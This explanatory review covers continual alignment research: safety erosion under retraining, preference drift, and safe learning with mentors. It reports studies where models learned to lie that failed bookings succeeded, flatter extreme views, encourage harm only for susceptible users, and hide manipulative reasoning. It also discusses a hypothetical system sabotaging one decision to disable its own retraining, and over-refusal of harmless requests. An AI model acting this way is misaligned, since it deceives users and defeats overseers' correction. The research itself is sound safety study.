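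The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) notes that developers now revise deployed models in successive versions, and that each round of training risks eroding the results of earlier ones. A system that learns from feedback every night goes through many more rounds.

The five benchmarks that Kleine Buening and colleagues used would not reveal such a loss, because none measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. The researchers acknowledge that users could reward replies that break safety rules, and that their method cannot by itself distinguish such feedback from benign feedback.

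### Holding a model near its earlier behaviour

Methods for continual alignment usually add a term to the training objective. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), the general form is roughly

total loss = loss on current preferences + λ × distance from earlier behaviour

A larger λ protects the old behaviour more strongly. Some methods also store past preferences and consult them during later training.

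Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two ways of protecting old behaviour. Both mix 500 stored prompts, some harmful and some harmless, into the 5,000 examples for each new task. One trains the model on a suitable reply to each prompt, which is a refusal if the prompt is harmful. The other trains it to match the original model's probabilities. The table shows averages over three task orders. The harmless requests are ones that look dangerous.

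| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With suitable replies | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With the original probabilities | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
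| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching the original probabilities preserves the model's earlier behavior, including its faults. Mistral still answers almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refuses three quarters of the harmless ones. The suitable replies make both models much safer, but Mistral then refuses most of the harmless requests too. Scores on the three new tasks are similar under all the methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss both problems.

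A penalty of this kind does not always work. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) penalised three models for moving away from their original output probabilities. For Qwen2.5, 33.5% of harmful requests succeeded with the penalty and 36.7% without it. The penalty hardly helped the other two models either. The results may differ because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far the model had moved on prompts chosen for safety, while Bach and colleagues wanted to avoid collecting safety data.

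Bach and colleagues had more success by measuring how strongly each new example would change the model's weights and training only on those with a moderate effect. This reduced Qwen2.5's rate to 10.2% without hurting its performance on the new tasks. The examples with the strongest effect were often questions with very short answers, which clashed with the model's wordy style. This filter may suit routine new tasks better than feedback about values, because when people change their minds, the examples that most contradict the model's current behaviour are likely to be the most important ones to train on.

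Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, studied the reverse problem, in which safety training erodes general ability. They describe stored examples and distance penalties as soft constraints, because both can still let a harmful change through. Their method finds the directions in which changing the weights would affect general ability and removes that part of each safety update. If an update is (3, 4) and only the first direction affects general ability, the model receives (0, 4). After two stages of safety training, Qwen2.5's average gain across their tests of safety and ability was 42.7% with the method and 34.0% without it. The protection is approximate and covers only the abilities the developers chose to measure.

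None of these methods can identify which old behaviour people still want. Suppose x describes the model's behaviour, where 0 is the old behaviour and 1 is what people want now, and training minimises (x − 1)² + λx². The minimum is at x = 1/(1 + λ), so with λ = 1 the model stops halfway, however often people repeat the correction. If developers instead penalise distance from the latest version of the model, the remaining gap halves with every round and is about 3% of its original size after five. But the model then learns a harmful habit just as easily if users keep rewarding it.

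Chen and colleagues distinguish forgetting, where a model loses behaviour that people still want, from conflict, where two current norms are incompatible. They find that most existing methods address only forgetting. They consider it promising to keep safety rules in frozen parts of a model and learn preferences in small adapters. But freezing the original weights does not by itself preserve safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained only adapters, and the models' safety still eroded because an adapter changes the output of the whole model. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) therefore proposes making the original model more resistant to forgetting before any later training.

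## People whose preferences change, on their own or through the system

A system meant to follow people's current wishes has to recognise when those wishes have changed. This is hard even if nothing has influenced people, because they often answer the same question differently on different days without having changed their values.

### The same question on different days

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependants, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. People could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart on average. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people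 wouldn't remember them. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

For each of the six comparisons, the researchers counted how often people departed from their own most common answer. For example, someone who chose patient A in eight of ten showings departed from it 20% of the time. The average rate ranged from 6% to 20% across the comparisons, and it was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

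This rate alone can't show whether anyone's values changed. Suppose one person's ten answers are AAAAABBBBB and another's are ABBABAABAB. Both chose each patient five times, but the first seems to have had a change of mind, while the second seems undecided. To look for changes of the first kind, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, which estimated how much each feature mattered to that person. They then divided people at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of their fitted models:

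| Repeated answers | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the features that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but starting from a more complicated model |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, and changed their relative importance a lot |

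It is unclear from these groups how much of the change was drift in values and how much was noise. People in the last group may have been rethinking their priorities or answering carelessly, and a model fitted to 60 careless answers will change between sessions even if the person's values don't. People in the first two groups may have settled on what matters to them, or may just have tired of reading eight features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why someone changed, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

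The instability made people harder to predict. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, though this model made more errors in every group. In the last group, errors also increased with time since training in three of four tests. Careless slips at a constant rate would have made a model equally wrong in every later session, so the increase suggests that something was changing, though it could have been people's attention rather than their values.

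A learner needs to know whether a person's new answer is an error or a change of mind, because older answers are useful in the first case but misleading in the second. Suppose a person gives an answer that doesn't match their real view 20% of the time. If their view is stable, their latest answer is right 80% of the time, and the majority of their last five answers is right 94% of the time. If they changed their mind after the third of those five answers, the latest answer is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 35% of the time.

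The study lasted no more than about two weeks, and none of the participants had to live with their decisions. People's views could change much more over several years, or after real experience of such choices.

### Nine centuries of values

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used historical texts to study changes in people's values too large for any experiment to follow, such as the rejection of slavery. They collected 38 gigabytes of books, legal documents and other writing from 1221 to 2022. They then trained a separate copy of two sizes of the open model Llama 3 on each century's texts, producing 18 models that stand in for the people of nine centuries. A questionnaire covering 19 aspects of morality and worldview turns each model's values into a list of numbers, so that the similarity between any two models can be measured.

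There are three tasks, each of which moves forward one century at a time:

- **Follow:** An AI system receives judgements from the current century's stand-in and has to match its values.
- **Predict:** The system receives the same judgements but scores more for matching the values of later centuries.
- **Coevolve:** The system's answers also train the stand-in, and the score depends on how close the stand-in comes to the values of later centuries.

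The simplest method retrains the system on each century's judgements. Two other methods train it on a forecast of future judgements. For example, if support for a harsh punishment fell from 60% to 50% over a century, a straight-line forecast for the next century would be 40%. The table gives the scores with direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each system built on the previous century's version.

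| Method | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current judgements | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Simple forecast | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| More elaborate forecast | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

The score for following is the sum of one similarity score for each of nine centuries, each at most 1, so it can't exceed 9. Retraining on current judgements did slightly better at following and, surprisingly, at predicting. The elaborate forecast did better on the third task, in which the system also influenced people. With RLHF, the elaborate forecast did best on the first two tasks if training started afresh each century, but on the third task both forecasts broke the model's ability to follow instructions.

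Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory. The stand-ins reflect historical trends only weakly, which is understandable, since each is a modern language model with some additional training on historical texts. Nearly all the texts are in English. The scoring in the last two tasks also rewards closeness to later values, so it would count growing cruelty over a century as progress. Researchers can use ProgressGym to compare methods for tracking changing values, but it can't yet show that any of them works on real people.

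### When a learner exploits its own influence

In the third task, the designers gave the AI system influence over the people it learned from. A deployed system can acquire an incentive to use such influence without anyone intending it, because people whose tastes have changed may be easier to predict or please. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when this happens and introduced the term auto-induced distribution shift for changes a system causes in the data it later sees. They don't consider every such shift bad. For example, a collision warning is meant to make drivers brake, which changes the data the system sees next. They are concerned about a learner that improves its score by changing people when its designers wanted it only to predict them better.

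Theories of performative prediction describe what happens when developers retrain a model on data it has influenced. Krueger and colleagues asked instead whether a learner that could raise its score by changing the data would discover this.

In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, the total squared error averages 2 per round with the intended predictions, but only about 1.25 if the learner always predicts zero for the first number and slightly above 0.5 for the second.

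Learners with ordinary training almost never found this trick, because their training adjusted each prediction according to its immediate error and the benefit arrived only in the next round. This changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to make their later predictions easier scored better, so they were more likely to be copied.

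A second test used a game in which an agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next move. The agents were supposed to maximize only their score on the current move, and so never cooperate. Again, agents trained the ordinary way passed, and those trained with population-based training often failed. Q-learning also failed, even without a population. It cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs because it wrongly credited current cooperation with points that came from earlier cooperation.

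The researchers then simulated a news service. Seeing an article at the top of the page always increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers with little interest in it used the service less. In 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and drove some kinds of readers away faster. These extra changes appeared only with learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker learners could not find the opportunity to cause them. Because the simulation had this influence on readers built in, the experiment shows only that a training method can increase it.

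As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through copies of the environment so that no learner benefited from changes it had made. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two small tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

The scoring rule was the same in each comparison, so a developer can't tell from the rule alone whether a system will learn to influence people. Companies may also add an outer selection process without thinking of it as training. If a company runs several versions of a chatbot for a month and keeps the one with the most satisfied users, it may select a version that made its users easier to satisfy, even if each training step rewarded only immediate reactions.

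### Different treatment for susceptible users

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice because so many users received it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a model can learn to reserve bad behaviour for the people who reward it. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. There were about 128,000 starting situations of four kinds:

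- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted to do something harmful and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, users who could not see the error disliked hearing about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful gave better ratings later if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the risks, and far more of them went ahead.
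- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The third case comes closest to changing what people want, because the model earned better ratings by first changing what the user decided to do. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

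In these runs, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged only them, giving the others appropriate answers. It also learned this when the background information did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

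Harmful encouragement can raise a model's average score even when only a small minority of users are susceptible, as long as the model can tell who they are. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and the encouragement gains one point with each of them and loses one with anyone else. A model that treats everybody the same would lose 0.96 points on average by giving it, since 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. A model that can tell users apart can give it only to the susceptible ones, gaining 0.02 points on average and losing nothing. A smaller minority makes the gain smaller and probably harder to learn, but never turns it into a loss.

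The safeguards worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model went from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no deterioration, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data improved some test scores while the harmful behaviour continued.

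Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The reasoning also quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for the users' benefit, but the model's messages did not mention this.

All the users were language models, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, so we can't infer from the results how common such targeting is in real products. The results still show that good average behaviour is weak evidence of safety when a system has information about the user it is talking to. Paid raters are harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it.

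### Which preferences should count

Even a system that knew exactly how people's preferences would develop would still need a rule for deciding which of them to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In an assistance game, what the person wants is unknown but fixed. Carroll and colleagues' model lets it change over time, and lets the system's actions affect the change. If θ stands for a person's preferences, the value of a course of action is

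U = sum over all times t of R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is the situation, aₜ is the system's action and R_θ is the reward according to preferences θ. Definitions of alignment differ mainly in which θ they put into each term.

For example, a news assistant might serve a reader called Maya, who likes local reporting, for ten days. The assistant can keep giving her local reporting or switch to celebrity gossip, which she would dislike on the first day and enjoy from the second day on. Under her original taste, each day of reporting is worth 6 points and each day of gossip 1. Under her new taste, reporting would be worth 2 and gossip 9.

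| Taste that judges each day | Leave her taste alone | Shift her taste | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial (the taste she started with) | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Leave alone |
| Current (her taste on that day) | 10 × 6 = 60 | 1 + 9 × 9 = 82 | Shift |
| Final (the taste she ends up with) | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 9 = 90 | Shift |

Judging the assistant by Maya's current or final preferences gives it a reason to change her taste. Training a recommendation system on clicks resembles judging by current preferences. RLHF resembles judging by final preferences, because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them.

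Judging by Maya's initial preferences protects her from the gossip, but it also rules out useful influence. Suppose the assistant instead offers science reporting, which she finds dull at first but comes to love, and the scores are the same as before. Judging by her initial taste would now deprive her of something she would value. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two mathematically identical examples, one in which a system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist and one in which a digital personal trainer gets a tired woman off the sofa. Most people would want different answers in the two cases, but no rule that uses only the scores can give different answers, because the scores are the same.

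Judging by initial preferences can also lead a system to change people. In another example, Derek dreams of becoming a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Carroll and colleagues consider five other definitions:

| Definition | Unwanted influence it can allow | Useful action it can rule out |
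|---|---|---|
| Judge by the preferences people would have had without the system | Pushing someone into a life they will hate, as with Derek | Helping people improve on how they would have developed anyway |
| Serve current preferences, but never alter how they would have developed | None, by design | Almost anything, including teaching |
| Consider only the immediate reward | Clickbait, which pays off at once and disappoints later | Plans that take time to pay off |
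| Judge by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Whatever the chosen preferences favour, including a change away from them | Whatever they undervalue |
| Act only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates the result at least as high as the system's absence | None that any of these preferences would object to | Often everything except doing nothing |

A planning horizon of one or two days would protect Maya from the gossip. Judged by current preferences, shifting her taste scores 1 against 6 for leaving it alone after one day, 10 against 12 after two, and 19 against 18 after three. But short horizons encourage clickbait, which is one reason YouTube explored longer ones.

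The last definition in the table is the most cautious. If leaving Maya's taste alone is treated as the same as the system being absent, shifting her taste fails this definition because the result scores 10 instead of 60 by her original taste. The assistant would therefore have to leave her taste alone whether it was offering gossip or science.

Online value learning doesn't avoid the problem. If the assistant has already shifted Maya's taste to gossip and its developers ask her again, she will truthfully say she wants more gossip. They can learn from her answer that her taste has changed, but not whether the assistant should have changed it. Carroll and colleagues warn that periodic retraining may therefore fail to free people from preferences that a system has helped to fix in place.

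Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is always a single, deeper preference behind changing tastes like Maya's for the system to learn. Even if there were, the system would have to infer it from biased and inconsistent answers, or find a way to put Maya in an ideal state of mind before asking her. Nobody knows how to do either reliably.

The examples are very simple, and they show that each definition can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the system has a clear option of doing nothing, which a widely used assistant may not have. Still, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences. An AI system may be able to do the same, though a person helping a friend rarely optimises a score as hard as a trained system does.

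### Learning from people who learn from the system

Maya's case involves one person. If millions of people learn from the same AI system while it learns from them, they might all settle on the same opinions and stop revising them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines this worry with a mathematical model, a simulation and data from real conversations.

In the model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking measurements that contain random errors, and combines them with the AI's stated view. The AI forms its view partly from everyone else's. Let N be the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's view, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. The group ends up confident in a false answer if

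(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

This happens because people count the same evidence more than once. A person's measurement influences the AI, and when the AI repeats it, everyone treats it as independent confirmation. With 100 people and weights of 0.2, each pass through this loop multiplies the group's confidence by 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Early errors soon outweigh new measurements, which arrive only at a steady rate. With weights of 0.05, the factor is 0.25, and the estimates approach the truth.

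A system with more users will probably give each of them less weight, and Qiu and colleagues note that people's trust also tends to fall as groups grow, so the condition may be harder to meet with millions of users than it seems. If the AI gave all its users a combined weight of 1, the condition would become λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the AI's view more than their own. The model also concerns questions with a true answer. Applying it to values is an analogy, because a moral opinion may have no equivalent of an independent measurement.

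In the simulation, the researchers had 100 copies of the language model GPT-4.1-Nano hold opinions on four topics from an online debating forum. In each round, another copy summarised everyone's opinions and presented the summary as an authority's view, and the 100 copies then updated their own. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. But these simulated people were all the same model, received no new evidence from the world, and were told to trust the authority. Real people differ more and can check claims for themselves.

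The real conversations come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages were. The trend in this variety turned downward at all three model version changes for which they had data.

The other results are more mixed. Over the whole year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers compared the most active users with themselves over time, variety fell after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different requests because it is better at some tasks. The ideas in people's messages to a chatbot are also an imperfect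 guide to what they believe.

The mechanism is plausible, and laboratory studies support part of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, conversations with AI can measurably change people's beliefs, and AI is often at least as persuasive as non-experts. But the evidence that AI is already freezing opinion is weak. Qiu and colleagues themselves point to forces that work against this, including fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions. A randomised experiment that changed what some users saw over a long period would provide much better evidence than the release dates of new versions.

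### Legitimate change and manipulation

An AI system that never changed anyone's mind would be a poor tutor or adviser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that much of AI's influence is harmless or even beneficial, and describes manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them.

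These definitions suggest asking whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. The assistant could tell Maya that it will include some science for a week to see whether she comes to like it, and she might well do so anyway. If it told her it was showing her gossip because gossip readers are easier to satisfy, she would probably object. In the booking task, the lie would fail as soon as the user could see the error message.

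Looking for a hidden objective is harder in a trained system. The learners in the news simulation had no plan to change anyone, but selection favoured those that happened to change people. Developers therefore also need to examine how a system changes people and how strongly its training rewards the change. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence, so they would often prefer a system with no incentive to change people's preferences to one with an incentive to preserve them. The second system might hide a good argument from Maya because it could change her mind.

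*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences. It compares the person's expected preferences with those they would have developed under a baseline, which in education might be a human tutor. Suppose science would make up 15% of Maya's reading after a month with a human editor, but 40% after a month with the assistant. That difference of 25 percentage points might exceed the limit and prompt a review. But a limit on size can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A single convincing article could exceed it, while a slow campaign might stay below it for a long time.

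Consent is more informative if people can consent to a process as well as a result. Maya can't endorse a love of science she doesn't yet have, but she can agree to a trial week and set the terms for ending it. The system then doesn't have to rely only on her original taste, which would reject the science, or only on her later taste, which might approve of anything. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people state preferences about how their own preferences may change, which their model doesn't allow.

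People also differ in whether they want AI to influence them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to persuade users. Some of them wanted to make their own decisions. Others feared bias, with some objecting to a "woke/liberal" viewpoint and others to a "white male eurocentric" one.

By these standards, the sales team that decided to write its own letters to clients changed its mind legitimately. The team had seen the assistant's letters and could explain its decision, and the assistant had not steered the team into it. The assistant should follow the new preference even though it contradicts half a year of feedback. If the assistant had kept the team's approval by hiding clients' complaints, that approval would deserve little weight, however sincere.

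Several of these tests need a baseline, an estimate of how people's preferences would have developed without the system. Developers can get one by giving some users a version that doesn't adapt to them, or by studying people who don't use the system. These comparisons will become less reliable if most people use similar systems and talk to others who do, because the comparison group will have changed too.

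## Mistakes that later feedback cannot undo

OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o, and Cursor changed the reward that had taught Composer to ask needless questions. Feedback helped in both cases because people could still correct the mistake when they noticed it. If an agent deletes a client's records or pays the wrong account, people may not be able to undo it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that in a task with many steps, an early irreversible action also limits which corrections are possible later.

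### When single decisions matter little

Paul Christiano, who led the first of the Atari studies, described the case in which later feedback is enough in his 2021 essay *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Developers then don't have to anticipate difficult decisions. When circumstances change, the system behaves badly for a while, but retraining adapts it and the total harm is small.

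The formal version uses three quantities:

- T is the number of decisions.
- ρ is the largest difference that one decision can make to the outcome, if the system behaves well from then on.
- k is the delay, or how many decisions pass before the system has learned from a given one.

The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that always does what people want, to at most the order of ρk√T. As in the proof for DAgger, Christiano replaces good decisions with the system's actual ones one at a time, so the shortfall is a sum of losses from single decisions, each at most ρ. Standard training methods keep such a sum to the order of √T if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). The losses of neural networks are not convex, and Christiano argues only informally that something similar should hold for them.

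Suppose the office assistant makes a million decisions, the worst of which costs £10, and learns from each before making the next. Leaving out constants, the bound is 10 × 1 × 1,000 = £10,000, or a penny per decision. If the assistant learns only after every 100 decisions, the bound is £1 million. If it can also sign contracts that might lose £1 million each, the bound is £1 billion even with immediate updates, which is too high to protect a firm of thirty people.

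The argument also needs accurate feedback. Christiano's proof assumes a perfect objective, and he considers finding a good one the main remaining difficulty. Nobody can calculate exactly how good each decision was, since that may depend on facts that emerge years later. The April 2025 version of ChatGPT is evidence against a later reviewer's view that existing techniques were good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved. Most of that version's answers mattered little individually, but more of the same ratings would have reinforced its flattery.

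Decisions that each have low stakes can still add up to serious harm. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI could still ruin such a world gradually if people didn't understand the steps.

Like DAgger's guarantee, the standard √T bound leaves out the errors caused by changes in what people want. If people reverse a preference every 1,000 decisions and the system needs 100 decisions to catch up, it will be wrong 10% of the time however long it runs. The system therefore has to update quickly relative to both how fast preferences change and how fast harm occurs.

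### Ten disasters in a million decisions

People care about the total number of irreversible mistakes, but a regret guarantee covers the average. If a learner's regret grows like √T and each mistake counts as one unit of regret, it makes about 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions, an average of 0.1%. If one mistake in a hundred is irreversible, that includes ten irreversible mistakes. Over 100 million decisions, the average falls to 0.01% while the number of irreversible mistakes rises to 100.

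The average error rate is even less informative when a system misbehaves deliberately. A system that does honest work in 999,999 decisions and sabotages one has an error rate a thousand times lower than the learner above. If it can recognise the decision that would let it disable its own retraining, it has no reason to misbehave earlier, so the earlier feedback contains no example of sabotage to learn from. Reviewers who check 10,000 decisions at random have about a 1% chance of seeing the one that matters, and even if they see it, it may be too late to respond.

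Christiano's definition excludes this case by assumption. A situation counts as low-stakes only if all the world's AI systems together could not quickly corrupt the training process or seize control. The bound therefore gives no evidence that a system able to do these things would not do them. Christiano addressed the other half of the problem in an earlier essay, *Learning with catastrophes*, which defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people will not accept it even once. Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, considers "generalization without room for mistakes" the most fundamental problem in controlling what AI systems are motivated to do. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* studies these rare failures, using the example of an engineering assistant that must never suggest a doomsday device.

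### Multiplying the chances of avoiding disaster

An agent cannot safely try actions to find out which are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that must choose between an action that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever, without knowing which is which. Many definitions of regret miss the loss from a wrong choice because they compare the agent only with how a better policy would do from the agent's current situation. An agent stuck with low reward forever then counts as successful, because no policy could do better from there.

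As a remedy, they study having the agent ask for help before acting. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), gives the agent a mentor who, when asked, shows what they would do in the current situation. Each step has a payoff equal to the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, at that step. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of getting through all the steps safely.

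Suppose one agent runs a 0.1% risk of disaster at each of 1,000 steps, while another is perfectly safe for 999 steps and certain to cause a disaster at the last. If we score each step by its probability of safety, both agents total 999, an average of 99.9%. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of completing every step without a disaster, which is about 37% for the first agent and zero for the second. An agent can therefore have a high total and average even when it will probably or certainly cause a disaster.

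Plaut and colleagues want two things to approach zero as the number of steps grows. One is regret, defined here as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The other is the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

They prove that no algorithm can achieve both in general. Suppose a million situations are spread evenly over 10,000 types. In each type, one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average risk of disaster of 1 in 40,000, and knowing the safe action for one type doesn't help with the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn about at most 1,000 types. It has to guess for the other 9,000, so it takes the risky action about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding disaster is about e⁻¹¹·²⁵, or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would have faced no risk.

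### What makes the guarantee possible

Four main assumptions change the result:

- The mentor follows one fixed policy. It need not be the best policy, but the guarantee only says that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor.
- The agent knows a family of policies that includes the mentor's, and this family is simple enough to learn from examples. In the case of the 10,000 types, the safe actions could form any pattern at all.
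- What is safe in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance d apart, using the mentor's answer for one in the other adds at most L × d to the risk, where L is a constant.
- The agent can measure how far its current situation is from those it has asked about.

A spot of 3 mm on an X-ray, for example, probably carries about the same risk of cancer as one of 3.1 mm. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, size alone is a poor measure of similarity, and the agent needs a measure that treats the two spots as different.

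The algorithm combines an ordinary learning method with a rule for when to ask a mentor. The learning method keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random moments, and lowers the weight of policies that don't match the answer. It then proposes an action. The agent takes that action if the mentor has recommended it in a situation close enough to the current one, and otherwise asks the mentor.

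The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the rule for when to ask limits how much risk each mistake can add. A stricter threshold for "close enough" reduces that risk but makes the agent ask more often. Plaut and colleagues tighten the threshold as the planned number of steps grows, at a rate that makes both the total added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero.

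The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding disaster to earning high reward in a world with irreversible changes. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and acts independently, so if the agent ends up somewhere bad, all the reward it misses afterwards counts against it. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense will also earn nearly as much total reward as the mentor, with a gap that is small relative to the length of the task. They believe this is the first proof that an agent can do well and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded, high-stakes environment without resets.

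The guarantee takes effect very slowly when situations have many features. With n features, the bound on the share of steps where the system asks a question is on the order of T^(−1/(2n+2)). For a million steps, ignoring constants, this is about 3% with one feature, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. The bound on the added risk of catastrophe shrinks at roughly the same rate. These are worst cases, and the researchers expect that examples collected beforehand could improve them a lot. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

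### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an approach that does not require a measure of similarity. Its agent considers many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. It takes the most probable models until they cover a fraction β of the total probability, say 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. The robot in Lavaland similarly planned for the worst plausible reward function. Cohen and Hutter's agent hands the decision to a mentor when its chosen plan's worst case is as bad as possible, or when the mentor might do much better.

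The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, some model fits every observation so far but predicts zero reward forever once the event occurs. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this model in its set, so its worst-case prediction is that causing the event will lead to zero reward from then on. It therefore chooses another action or asks the mentor. With high probability, the agent will never cause the event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers don't need to list the bad events or even know how to describe them.

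The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. The probability that it fails is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where β is the agent's level of pessimism, w is its initial probability for the true model, and c is the relative weight of the model in which the event ends all reward. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, β must be above 0.9999999 to keep this limit below 1%. Having the mentor make all the decisions for a period before the agent takes over can raise w, which reduces the pessimism needed.

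In the long run, this agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor for help approaches zero. But Cohen and Hutter could not say how quickly this happens, and the agent's decisions are intractable to compute except with very simple sets of models.

A newer design is simpler and does come with a rate for how often the agent does worse than its best mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give the agent real rewards between 0 and 1 but let it believe that a reward of −L is possible. Once the agent has become used to high rewards, it has little to gain from a new plan and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1. With L = 1,000, this happens if even its best plan carries about a 0.2% chance of receiving −1,000 at every step from then on. The agent also follows a mentor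 at random times to learn from them, with a probability that falls to 1% per step by the millionth step. It does at least about as well as its best mentor in all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, which is about 10,000 of the first million.

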